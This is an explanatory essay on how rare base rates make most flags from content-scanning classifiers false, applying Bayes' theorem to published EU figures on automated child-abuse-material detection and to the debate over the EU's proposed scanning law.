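# Base rates and error costs when AI classifiers police content at population scale

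## Why most alarms can be false when the target is rare

A classifier is a program that sorts items into one of two classes. When it polices online content, an item may be an emailed photograph, a chat message or an answer that an AI model has just written, and the classes are roughly "breaks the rules" and "fine". Companies use classifiers because no human staff could look at everything that passes through a large service. Nearly all of it is innocent, at least of the gravest offences. A classifier that wrongly flags only one innocent item in a thousand can therefore still be wrong about almost every item it flags.

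The effect follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, so it also applies to blood tests, lie detectors and burglar alarms. Psychologists call failing to account for it the base-rate fallacy.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Most classifiers score each item and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold, which the operator can adjust. Flagging happens before any person reviews the item. The classifier may flag a real violation (a true positive) or leave it unflagged (a false negative, or miss). It may also flag an innocent item (a false positive, or false alarm) or leave it unflagged (a true negative).

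The *base rate* is the share of examined items that are violations. *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are violations, and the *false discovery rate* is one minus precision.

It is easy to run the last two together, and much of the trouble starts there. A developer can measure sensitivity on a pile of known violations and the false positive rate on a pile of known innocent items, and the relative size of the piles makes no difference to either figure. Precision begins at the other end, with a flag, and tells us how likely that flag is to be right. This is what matters to the employee who has to open the flagged file, and to the person who sent it. Tests on the two piles cannot supply it until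 someone adds the base rate. (Companies also attach the phrase "error rate" to several different quantities, so a bare figure means little without its denominator.)

### The formula

Suppose a service examines N items, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f. Then N·b items are violations and N·(1 − b) are innocent. The classifier flags a share s of the violations, which makes N·s·b true flags, and a share f of the innocent items, which makes N·f·(1 − b) false ones. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

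precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The number of messages, N, cancels out of the formula for precision, so scale alone does not make precision worse. A classifier has the same precision on a service with ten thousand messages as on one with ten billion if violations are equally common on both. But the larger service will have more false flags, which affect more people.

When violations are rare, 1 − b is close enough to one to ignore, and the formula reduces to a comparison of s·b with f. Since s cannot exceed one, most flags will be false whenever the false positive rate is well above the base rate, even if the classifier catches every violation.

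The same relation is often handier in odds:

odds of a violation after a flag = (s / f) × (b / (1 − b))

The fraction s / f is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a violation than an innocent item. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a likelihood ratio of 900, so a flag is strong evidence by most standards. But a flag only multiplies the prior odds of a violation by this ratio. If the odds were even, they become 900 to 1, but if they were 1 to 370,000, they become about 1 to 410.

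### Microsoft's 9.6 billion items

Odds of 1 to 370,000 are realistic. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) reviews the temporary EU law that allows email and messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Microsoft reported processing 9.6 billion content items worldwide in 2024 and identifying over 26,000 as CSAM. That is 0.00027%, or about one item in 370,000. The share was the same in 2023, when Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items and identified over 32,000 as CSAM.

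We can use 0.00027% as the base rate for now, although it is only the share that Microsoft detected. Providers rely heavily on hash matching, which compares a file's numerical fingerprint with a list of those of known illegal files, so it cannot find a picture that isn't listed. The European Commission names only Google and Yubo, a social app, as reporting that they use AI classifiers to look for new material. The true share on Microsoft's services is therefore probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

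Now imagine that a company ran a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate over all 9.6 billion items. Both rates are invented for the example. In counts, the year would look like this:

| | Really CSAM | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23,400 | 9.6 million | 9.62 million |
| Not flagged | 2,600 | 9.59 billion | 9.59 billion |
| Total | 26,000 | 9.6 billion | 9.6 billion |

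Of the 9.62 million flagged items, 23,400 are real, so precision is 0.24%. A reviewer opening them in random order would see about 410 innocent items for every real one.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 410,000 for half the flags to be true, and to about 1 in 3.7 million for nine in ten to be true. Raising the true positive rate would hardly improve precision. A classifier that caught all 26,000 items, with the same 0.1% false positive rate, would have a precision of 0.27% instead of 0.24%.

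The base rate is uncertain, but most flags would be false even if the true rate were much higher. If the real number of violations were ten times what Microsoft found, precision would rise to 2.4%. If it were a hundred times, meaning Microsoft had missed 99 of every 100 violations, precision would reach about 20%, and four in five flags would still be false. Precision would be even lower on other services. LinkedIn, for example, told the European Commission that it had processed over 22 million images and over 2 million videos from the EU in 2024 and found a single image of CSAM. The hypothetical classifier would raise about 24,000 false flags on that material.

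The classifier is still useful as a first filter. It has reduced 9.6 billion items to 9.6 million while keeping nine-tenths of the violations, which are now about 900 times as concentrated as before. But a flag alone is not enough to conclude that an item is a violation.

### What "99.9% accurate" leaves out

The next table gives precision for a classifier with 90% sensitivity at several base rates and false positive rates. The bottom row is the Microsoft figure.

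| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 370,000 | 0.02% | 0.24% | 20% | 71% |

Every row of the 0.1% column describes the same classifier, and a vendor could truthfully say in each case that it clears 99.9% of innocent items. Yet the share of flags that are correct falls from almost all in the top row to almost none in the bottom row.

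"99.9% accurate" can also mean that the classifier gives the right verdict on 99.9% of all items. The imaginary classifier meets that definition too, since its 9.6 million errors are 0.1% of 9.6 billion. But a program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.9997%, while finding nothing. When the target is this rare, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the classifier is right about innocent items.

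### Psychological tests and computer break-ins

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone scanned email. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, considered the tests that clinicians used to classify patients and predict how they would fare. A clinician who knows how common a condition is can often predict accurately without a test, by giving every patient the likelier diagnosis. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is useful only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone. They found this hard or impossible to judge for most published tests because, they wrote, "Base rates are virtually never reported."

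A program that never flags anything is the extreme case of their standard, and the imaginary classifier does not make fewer errors than that program. It is fair to object that the standard counts all errors equally, when missing a spy or a picture of an abused child is worse than a false alarm. But that objection concerns how to weight the errors, not how many there are.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, Meehl and Rosen had also noticed that their clinical colleagues tended to equate a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy, now called precision.

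Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made the same point about software that monitors a computer system's logs for break-ins. It opens with a medical example. Suppose a test is right about 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, one security officer, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions. If each intrusion left traces in ten records, the base rate was 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a sensitivity of 70%, which he thought more realistic, about 58% would be real at the same false positive rate. At a false positive rate of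 1 in 1,000, the officer would face some 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expected that everyone would stop caring about the alarms.

He grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each and counted false alarms per event. If he had counted per user or per day, the base rate would have been quite different, and so would the false positive rate that the detector needed. Likewise, a rate measured on single messages cannot be used as the rate for the accounts that send them.

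Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors and found that several produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms. The detectors that did best mostly looked for signatures of past attacks, though he cautioned that the results might not carry over to the field. In one large evaluation of signature-based systems, sensitivity fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. Content scanning has a similar divide between hash matching, which recognises files already on a list, and classifiers, which assess unknown material by its features.

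He saw no reason to expect faster computers to help. They would produce more log records, but intrusions would probably not increase as quickly, so the base rate would fall.

### Spies and loyal employees

The best-known table on the subject comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed for the US National Academies whether lie-detector tests could screen government staff for spies. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 were spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It set the threshold in two ways. The last column here is calculated by division.

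| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The second setting classifies over 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight out of ten spies. Declaring everyone loyal without any testing would be right 99.9% of the time. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test reduces both. The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening at the Department of Energy's laboratories offered an unacceptable choice between too many loyal employees falsely judged deceptive and too many threats left undetected.

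The committee offered its figures as illustrations and warned readers not to take the exact numbers literally. It assumed the simplest common model of how the two kinds of error trade off, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold under any credible alternative. It also thought 0.90 was better than polygraphs achieve in the field, so the real trade-off would be worse than the table shows.

A comparison later in the book applies best to other kinds of screening. The National Research Council applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed were guilty, depending on the threshold, whereas between 95% and 99.5% of the employees who failed were innocent of spying. When the committee varied accuracy, threshold and base rate in turn, the base rate mattered by far the most. An agency can therefore learn very little about how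 the test will do on its whole staff from a good record in police interviews, where there is already a reason to suspect the person being tested.

The National Research Council compared polygraph screening with medical screening, in which doctors sometimes use imperfect tests to look for uncommon diseases. It observed that in the medical cases, either the first test is much more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test exists for people who test positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the committee advised that a failed polygraph should at most trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee.

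The odds form shows how strong a follow-up check must be. After a flag from the imaginary Microsoft classifier, the odds of a real violation are about 1 to 410. A second check would need a likelihood ratio of about 410 just to bring those odds to even, and its errors would have to be independent of the first classifier's. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely to misclassify the same holiday photographs. If they do, the second adds much less evidence than its own test results suggest.

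### Percentages and counts

People find this hard partly because of how the figures are presented. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a problem about breast-cancer screening. One per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. A woman with a positive test therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%, which is close to the test's sensitivity and about ten times too high.

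The same problem is much easier to solve with counts, because they already include the base rate that people might otherwise forget. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, and checked their working as well as their answers. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% of the time when they used counts. In a shorter version with fewer calculation steps, the figures were 28% and 50%. A second experiment, with 15 students, found no benefit from stating the figures as relative frequencies in percentages, so the gain seems to come from using whole numbers of cases.

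Later research still finds this effect, but it is smaller than those first results suggest. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which only 24% of people solved such problems when they saw counts, compared with 4% when they saw probabilities.

Opponents of mass scanning have adopted the method. In *Chat Control* (2023), a talk on the EU's scanning proposals, Vera Wilde argued that low false positive rates "can sound dazzling" until they are translated into numbers of people. The translation is useful to both sides, since it shows the 23,400 real items as plainly as the 9.6 million false alarms. It won't help everyone, though, because Weber and colleagues found that many people who went wrong with counts had first turned them back into percentages.

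## What a published error rate measures

Converting an error rate into a number of people requires knowing its denominator, and companies use several different ones. For example, we can calculate three different rates from LinkedIn's scanning of files from the EU in the second half of 2021. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), the first of two official reviews of the temporary scanning law, LinkedIn processed 8 million images and videos. Reviewers examined 75 files as potential CSAM and confirmed 31. No user appealed.

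LinkedIn measured its error rate by reversals after appeals and published a figure of 0%. But 44 of the 75 files turned out not to be CSAM, a false discovery rate of 59%. If LinkedIn's tools flagged all 75, they wrongly flagged about one in 180,000 innocent files, a false positive rate of 0.00055%. All three figures are calculated correctly, so a defender of the scanning could quote 0% or 0.00055%, and an opponent could quote 59%.

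The European Commission conceded in the same review that the companies' approach "does not necessarily reflect the definition of 'false positives' in statistics".

### What the companies counted in 2024

The second review, which the European Commission published in 2025, has the same difficulty. Providers gave no separate figures for separate technologies. They also did not use the EU's standard reporting form, which they said had arrived too late in the period. The results for 2024 were these:

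| Company | Published figure | What it divides | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | 10 flags that reviewers did not confirm, out of 1,834 flags | False discovery rate for hash matching |
| Meta | 0.12% | About 1,800 items restored, out of 1.5 million acted on | Overturn rate |
| Yubo | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, out of all flags | Roughly a false discovery rate, for grooming and unknown material |
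| LinkedIn | 0% | No actions reversed, out of no appeals | Zero divided by zero |
| Microsoft | None | | |

None of these figures is a false positive rate, because none uses the number of innocent items as its denominator. Outsiders can't calculate one for Google, Meta or Yubo either, because those companies did not report how many items they scanned.

Google's figure comes closest to measuring how far a reader can trust a flag. But it covers only hash matching. Google also uses AI classifiers to find unknown material, and we expect more mistakes there. The figure is also based on only ten errors. The 2023 rate was 1.14%, or 18 errors in 1,576 flags, and with so few errors the apparent halving since then could be chance.

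Yubo's 13%, down from 20% the year before, is the only figure in the table for unknown material and grooming. A moderator may find a conversation worrying and still judge that it breaks no rule, so "no action" doesn't quite mean "innocent". The European Commission also presents the remaining 87% as an "accuracy rate", but this is precision, the share of flags that moderators confirmed. The Commission then cites research in which grooming detectors reached an accuracy of 92%, where accuracy means the share of all verdicts that were correct. A program that never flags anything can do better than 92% on that measure, so the two percentages can't be compared.

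In Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232*, the company calls its 0.12% an "overturn rate", which is a better name than the "error ratio" in the official table. A mistake enters this count only if the sender appeals and Meta then agrees. In 2024 users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items, or 5%. The figure contains no information about the other 95%. The two reviews together show how much the rate depends on appeals (the last column is calculated here for 2023 and 2024):

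| Year | Items acted on | Appealed | Restored | Restored, of items acted on | Restored, of items appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.6 million | 29,000 | 3,700 | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| 2023 | 3.6 million | 254,500 | 11,600 | 0.32% | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 1.5 million | 76,900 | 1,800 | 0.12% | 2.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023 the overturn rate rose more than fivefold, while the share of appeals that succeeded fell by almost two-thirds. Neither column shows whether Meta's matching got better or worse, because the number of appeals rose almost ninefold in the same year. If Meta was wrong about unappealed items in 2024 as often as it was about appealed ones, the true error rate would be 2.3%, about twenty times the published figure. The true rate is probably lower, since people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, but this is a guess.

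Meta could replace the guess with a measurement. It reports that human reviewers audit daily samples of the media its technology detects as CSAM. The share they reject would be a false discovery rate that doesn't depend on who complains, but Meta doesn't give the results of the audits.

Microsoft told the European Commission that it had too little data to calculate a rate. It received no appeals, but it reversed decisions connected with 34 items.

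The European Commission concluded that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm flagged material. Only Google and Yubo reported what reviewers did with flags, so the conclusion is well supported for one company's hash matching but much less so for classifiers. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-protection groups, points out that unknown images flagged as potential CSAM would go through several steps of verification, including human review. These checks should lower the error rate among reports that reach the police, though reviewers would still have to open the innocent pictures.

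In a press release, the European Pirates, a party that campaigns against the EU's scanning proposals, noted that police find no more than 25% of the disclosed communications criminally relevant, and called the other 75% "false positives". Some of those must be innocent pictures, but the European Commission lists other reasons why a report may not become a case: it may contain real CSAM but too little information to investigate, it may concern a suspect police already know from another report, or the material may be exploitative without being criminal under national law. A much-shared video of real abuse with nothing to identify the sender could therefore count as an error under the Pirates' definition but not under Google's.

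The EU's Digital Services Act, a broader law on online services, allows the same confusion. Article 15 requires companies above a certain size to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated moderation, they must describe its purpose and safeguards and give indicators of its accuracy and "possible rate of error". The Act does not define that rate. The same article separately requires online platforms to report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, so a platform that presents its overturn rate as its error rate adds little to what it must already disclose.

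### How 99% precision became a 0.1% false positive rate

Official documents can also mislabel a figure. Thorn is a US nonprofit that makes Safer, a widely used set of tools for finding CSAM. The European Commission writes in its 2025 review that Thorn's classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate".

It doesn't mean that. At 99% precision, 1% of flags are false. To get from there to a false positive rate we also need the sensitivity and the base rate. Rearranging the odds formula from the previous section gives the base rate at which the two figures would fit together:

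b / (1 − b) = (f / s) × (precision / (1 − precision))

With a false positive rate f of 0.1% and a sensitivity s of 90%, the right-hand side is (0.001 / 0.9) × 99, or 0.11, so the base rate b is about 10%. Even a classifier with 100% sensitivity would need a base rate of 9%. The sentence could therefore be true of a seized hard drive or a laboratory test set, but not of ordinary messages. At the Microsoft base rate of 1 in 370,000, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would reach 99% precision only if its false positive rate were about 1 in 41 million.

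The European Commission's source for the 99% is an announcement by Thorn (2021) that Safer had become available on Amazon's cloud marketplace. Thorn wrote that Safer had fingerprinted more than 6.7 billion files since 2019, that its users had identified over 183,000 CSAM files, and that its precision was 99% for both known and unknown material. The announcement gave no false positive rate, sensitivity, test set or method, and it did not separate hash matching from the classifier. If a 0.1% false positive rate had applied to all 6.7 billion files, Safer would have produced 6.7 million false flags, and its precision would have been under 3%. The 99% and the 0.1% in the European Commission's sentence therefore can't both describe what Thorn announced.

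The 0.1% probably came from an older figure. *EU-backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws, manufacturer admits* (Muffett, 2024) reposts an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money, which discusses an earlier official claim that Thorn's software was 99.9% accurate. That figure was also a precision rate, and at 99.9% precision, 0.1% of flags are false. Somebody seems to have changed the precision to 99% but kept the 0.1% and mislabelled it.

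Critics have made the opposite mistake. In the same article, Kris Shrishak, of an Irish civil-liberties group, assumes that 0.1% of flagged pictures are false positives and estimates that this could mean tens of thousands of false positives a month in Europe. Companies would have to flag tens of millions of pictures a month to produce that many, but the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, received 2.65 million files concerning the EU in all of 2024. His estimate makes more sense if 0.1% is the share of innocent pictures that the software flags.

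The older claim at least gave a sensitivity of 80% at 99.9% precision, meaning the classifier missed 20% of the CSAM in the test data. But precision in a bench test depends on how much CSAM the testers included. If half the test files were CSAM, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.08%, and the classifier's precision would be 0.27% at the Microsoft base rate. If only 1% of the files were CSAM, the implied false positive rate is a hundred times lower, and precision at the Microsoft base rate would be about 21%. A reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing the share of CSAM in the test set.

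Follow the Money sought more detail, but the European Commission withheld a paper by Thorn called "False Positive Mitigation". Euronews (2024) reported that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found the refusal to disclose Thorn's papers wrongful. The journalists got the papers from the Swedish government instead. "False Positive Mitigation" was "sparse on details", according to Muffett's repost. Thorn acknowledged in the papers that no technology is infallible, that companies choose how accurate they want their systems to be, and that this choice affects how much illegal material they find.

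*Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse* (Ars Technica, 2024) reports that Kevin Guo, the head of Hive, which distributes the classifier, also declined to share error statistics. He argued that platforms would not be interested in a tool if "99 out of a hundred things" it flagged were wrong. This is reasonable, since platforms pay their reviewers by the hour. It suggests that paying customers set their thresholds high enough to get a precision well above 1%, but we can't tell from it whether that precision is 10% or 99%.

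### Why rare errors are hard to count

A classifier that flags none of 10,000 innocent pictures may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of no false flags in n innocent pictures is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf). That chance drops to 5% when n × f is about 3. So at the usual 95% confidence level, n tests without a false flag rule out only rates above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

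If a classifier makes no false flags in a test of 10,000 innocent pictures, the upper limit on its false positive rate is 0.03%. Over Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, that would allow up to 2.9 million false flags a year. For nine in ten flags on that service to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 3.7 million, as calculated in the previous section. To demonstrate such a rate, the developer would need to test 11 million innocent pictures without a false flag. The test would also have to use the kind of pictures people send each other, including children at the beach and babies in the bath, because a test on landscapes would prove very little.

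A company that has already deployed a classifier can put an upper limit on its false positive rate much more easily. False flags can't outnumber flags, so when almost everything is innocent, the rate can hardly be higher than the share of items flagged. According to Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025), Safer processed 112.3 billion images and videos in 2024. Thorn's *Today the internet is safer* attributes just under 2 million detections that year to hash matching and over 2.2 million to the classifiers that look for unknown material. If those classifiers examined every file, their false positive rate was at most about 1 in 50,000, even if every flag was wrong. A rate of 0.1% would have produced about 112 million false flags. Thorn does not state how many files went through the classifiers, though, and a rate of 0.1% is still possible if they examined only about 2% of the total.

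The limit is looser for text. Thorn's *Safer impact report 2026* (2026) states that the text classifier flagged 1.3 million of 318.5 million lines in 2025, or 0.4%. The real false positive rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4%, depending on how many flags reviewers confirmed.

### Looking for what the classifier missed

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because reviewers normally see only what the classifier has flagged. The European Commission reports that Google monitors whether its tools miss CSAM, but the review includes no figure for misses from any company.

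The straightforward way to estimate missed violations is to review a random sample of unflagged items, but the sample would have to be very large. The imaginary classifier in the previous section missed 2,600 violations among 9.59 billion unflagged items, or one in 3.7 million. A sample would need about 11 million items to contain three misses on average. A reviewer who opened one item every five seconds, eight hours a day, every day, would need more than five years to finish. Nearly all of those items would be private messages that nobody had any reason to suspect.

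Score-weighted sampling is more efficient than sampling every item at the same rate, because a missed violation is more likely to score just below the threshold than near zero. The company samples heavily from the higher scores and lightly from the lower ones. To correct for the uneven sampling, it divides the number of violations found in each band by the share of items sampled there. If reviewers check one item in 200 in a band, each violation they find counts as 200.

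Here is how that might look for the same imaginary classifier, with 50,000 items reviewed in each of two bands:

| Score | Unflagged items | Violations in the sample | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10 million | 10 | 2,000 | About 3,400 |
| Everything lower | 9.58 billion | 0 | 0 | About 575,000 |

The company now has a good estimate for the first band, from far fewer reviews than a random sample would need. With 23,400 violations caught and an estimated 2,000 missed, it could announce a sensitivity of 92%. But by the rule of three, finding no violations in a sample of 50,000 low-scoring items still allows for up to 575,000 violations in that band, which would put sensitivity at about 4%. The sample can't rule this out, although the true number may be far lower, and any violations in that band are the ones the classifier is worst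 at recognising.

Random sampling of flags is much easier, since a few hundred or a few thousand reviews are enough to estimate precision well. The company can then calculate the false positive rate from the number of false flags and the number of items scanned. If reviewers instead start with the highest scores and stop when time runs out, the share of flags they confirm will overstate precision.

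### Hash matching and the one in 50 billion

Hash matching looks for files on a known list, so testers can check whether the tool finds them. The best-known program is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion "on the basis of testing", citing 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, one of the program's developers.

By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would require testing 150 billion innocent pictures without a false match. Testers can reach such numbers more easily by counting comparisons, because a million pictures checked against a million listed fingerprints make a trillion comparisons. But then the rate applies to each comparison, and every picture sent is compared with the whole list. With nine million entries on the list, 1 in 50 billion per comparison would become about 1 in 5,600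 per picture. The European Commission does not specify whether its rate is per comparison or per picture. Thorn's totals suggest that hash matching has a false match rate far below 1 in 5,600 in practice, because Safer's matches, right and wrong together, came to only about one file in 56,000.

People in the industry also cite an even lower rate, one false positive in a trillion. Wilde (2026) complains in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that nobody has published the method behind it. She cites the researcher Steinebach, who thinks the figure may be partly a test result and partly a mathematical derivation. She adds that independent researchers can't settle the matter because they have no access to the real CSAM database and have to test on substitutes.

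Even a correct figure of this kind covers only cases where two different pictures get matching fingerprints. At 1 in 50 billion per picture, we would expect less than one such match in the 21.3 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2023 and 2024. Yet Microsoft reversed decisions connected with 34 items, and Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024. In its first review, the European Commission suggested that such results may occur because the EU has no common list of fingerprints that it has confirmed as illegal, and because the legal definition of CSAM differs between countries, notably between the EU and the US. A program may correctly recognise a listed picture and still produce a false flag because the picture should not be on the list, or is legal where the sender lives.

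### Does unknown material have an error rate?

Wilde's main argument concerns material that is on no list. She separates two choices lawmakers must make in any scanning law, whom to scan and what to look for. The first sets the base rate, and she accepts that better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce the resulting false alarms. The second determines whether there are confirmed answers to check results against. Known material has them because analysts have confirmed each picture before listing it. Unknown material doesn't, and by definition nobody can supply them. She concludes that scanning for unknown material has no error rate at all, rather than a high or uncertain one, and writes that "there is no quantity there to improve."

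This matters for the EU's proposed permanent law, which applies one standard of reliability to known material, unknown material and grooming alike. One of its recitals calls for regular checks of false positive and false negative rates on representative samples of data. Wilde objects that nobody can assemble a representative sample of unknown material, because by definition nobody has identified it.

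The error rate is defined even though, as she says, there is no ready-made collection to test on. Borderline cases aside, a picture either shows the abuse of a child or doesn't, whether or not anyone has catalogued it. A year's messages therefore contain a definite number of unknown violations, and a classifier flags a definite share of them. A random sample of those messages is representative of them, even though nobody knows beforehand what they contain.

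Reviewers identify false alarms by checking what the classifier has flagged. Yubo's 13% was measured this way. The LinkedIn figures at the start of this section also depend on review, because 25 of the 31 files that its reviewers confirmed as CSAM were previously unknown. The reviewers needed no catalogue of unknown CSAM to determine that the other 44 of the 75 suspected files were not CSAM.

Her argument is much stronger for misses. She cites the statistician I. J. Good's 1953 work on species that a survey has not yet found, which built on Alan Turing's ideas. A sample can show roughly how much of a population belongs to unseen species, but not which species they are. Even that estimate assumes that the population stays the same, whereas offenders try to avoid detection. The empty low-score sample in the table above has a similar weakness, because the upper limit it puts on the number of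 misses is too high to be much use.

One partial remedy is to wait. Some pictures that are unknown in January will be on the lists by December, because police have seized them or a user has reported them. If a company has kept the classifier's scores with the files' fingerprints, it can check how many of those pictures the classifier flagged in January. This measures the classifier's sensitivity to unknown material, but only to the part that somebody eventually found by other means. The company also has to keep records about a great many innocent files.

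Wilde also makes a narrower and more defensible claim, that nobody can establish the accuracy of such a classifier before using it. A bench test can compare two classifiers or identify a bad one, but it can't show how either will perform on a service whose ordinary traffic the testers have never seen. A law that permits scanning only after proof of reliability therefore requires evidence that only scanning can provide, though companies that already scan voluntarily could supply some of it.

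Prosecutors at ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, found false positive rates of 5% to 7% when they tested classifiers on seized material in internal research. The classifiers wrongly flagged images of babies in nappies and of flowers. At 5%, Microsoft's traffic would generate 480 million false flags a year. But these were research systems set to miss as little as possible, and no messaging company could run one at that threshold, so the rates don't show how often a deployed classifier would be wrong. The flowers are better evidence than the percentage, because they show that a classifier can rely on features that have nothing to do with abuse. ECLAG's comparison of detection technology to a metal detector, which responds only to metal, therefore suits hash matching better than it suits classifiers.

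Wilde's final proposal is more modest than "no quantity" suggests. For known material, she would require companies to measure performance on unfiltered traffic and publish the results periodically. For unknown material, she would allow a scanning order only if someone had first registered a plan specifying who will establish which flagged and unflagged items are really CSAM, how, when and against what baseline. The plan would also have to specify who draws the sample. Thorn's *Protecting Children from Sexual Abuse* (2022) raised this problem about a related part of the EU's proposal, which would let companies send a "representative data set" to a new EU centre for a risk analysis. Thorn warned that companies should not be able to pick the data to their liking.

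## The argument against scanning everyone's messages, and the replies

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed the permanent law that Wilde criticises. Authorities could order email and messaging companies to search their users' communications for known and unknown CSAM, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. The original text also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Opponents call the proposal "chat control" and object to it on several grounds, including privacy and the security of encryption. The objection from error rates has four premises:

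1. Very few messages contain what the scanner looks for.
2. People send an enormous number of messages.
3. No classifier has a false positive rate low enough to make up for this.
4. Further checks, such as waiting for several flags or having a person look, cannot repair the errors.

Opponents conclude that most flags would be false and that a great many innocent people would be flagged. Scanning more messages increases the number of false flags without changing precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision falls when the targeted content is rarer, even though the number of false flags hardly changes. A reply can therefore refute one conclusion without refuting the other. Neither conclusion shows how many false flags would be too many.

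### The scientists' letters

In a series of open letters, security and privacy researchers have argued against scanning everyone's messages. The July 2023 letter had over 300 signatories, according to *Open letter* (2023) from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The signatories did not expect anyone to build, within 10 to 20 years, a scanner that could run on users' own devices and recognise even known child abuse material with an acceptable number of errors. They predicted that scanning the EU messages of a single app would cause millions of errors a day. They thought errors could fall to an acceptable level only if scanning were limited to people already under suspicion. The fullest reply came from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tip line for online child abuse. Its *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* quotes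 the letter passage by passage.

In May 2024, a second letter, signed by hundreds of experts, warned of millions of false positives per day, according to TechCrunch's *EU plan to force messaging apps to scan for child sexual abuse* (2024). The letter's worked example is discussed below. A third letter, in September 2025, had over 500 signatories from 34 countries. In *‘Danger to Democracy’*, Breyer, a former Pirate member of the European Parliament and a leading campaigner against the proposal, quotes that letter's claim that no machine-learning algorithm can detect unknown CSAM "without committing a large number of errors". Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed the latest letter, which urged the EU, on the eve of a 2 December meeting of national ambassadors, to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

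The growing list of names shows how widely security researchers share this view, but it adds no measurements. The 2024 worked example is more useful because we can check its assumptions one at a time.

### Choosing whom to scan

It is hard to dispute that violations are rare in ordinary traffic. Microsoft found about one violation per 370,000 items. The best reply is that a law need not require scanning ordinary traffic. *Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), by the child-protection coalition ECLAG, points out that an order under the proposal would cover only a part of a service, or certain users, with a significant risk of abuse. The order would apply for a limited time, and only after other measures had failed.

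With 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate, half of all flags are correct when about one item in 900 is a violation. To reach that point, the order would have to be narrowed to a part of the service with a base rate about 410 times Microsoft's overall figure. A chat room notorious for trading abuse pictures might have a rate that high, but the rate across all image messages on a popular app would be far lower.

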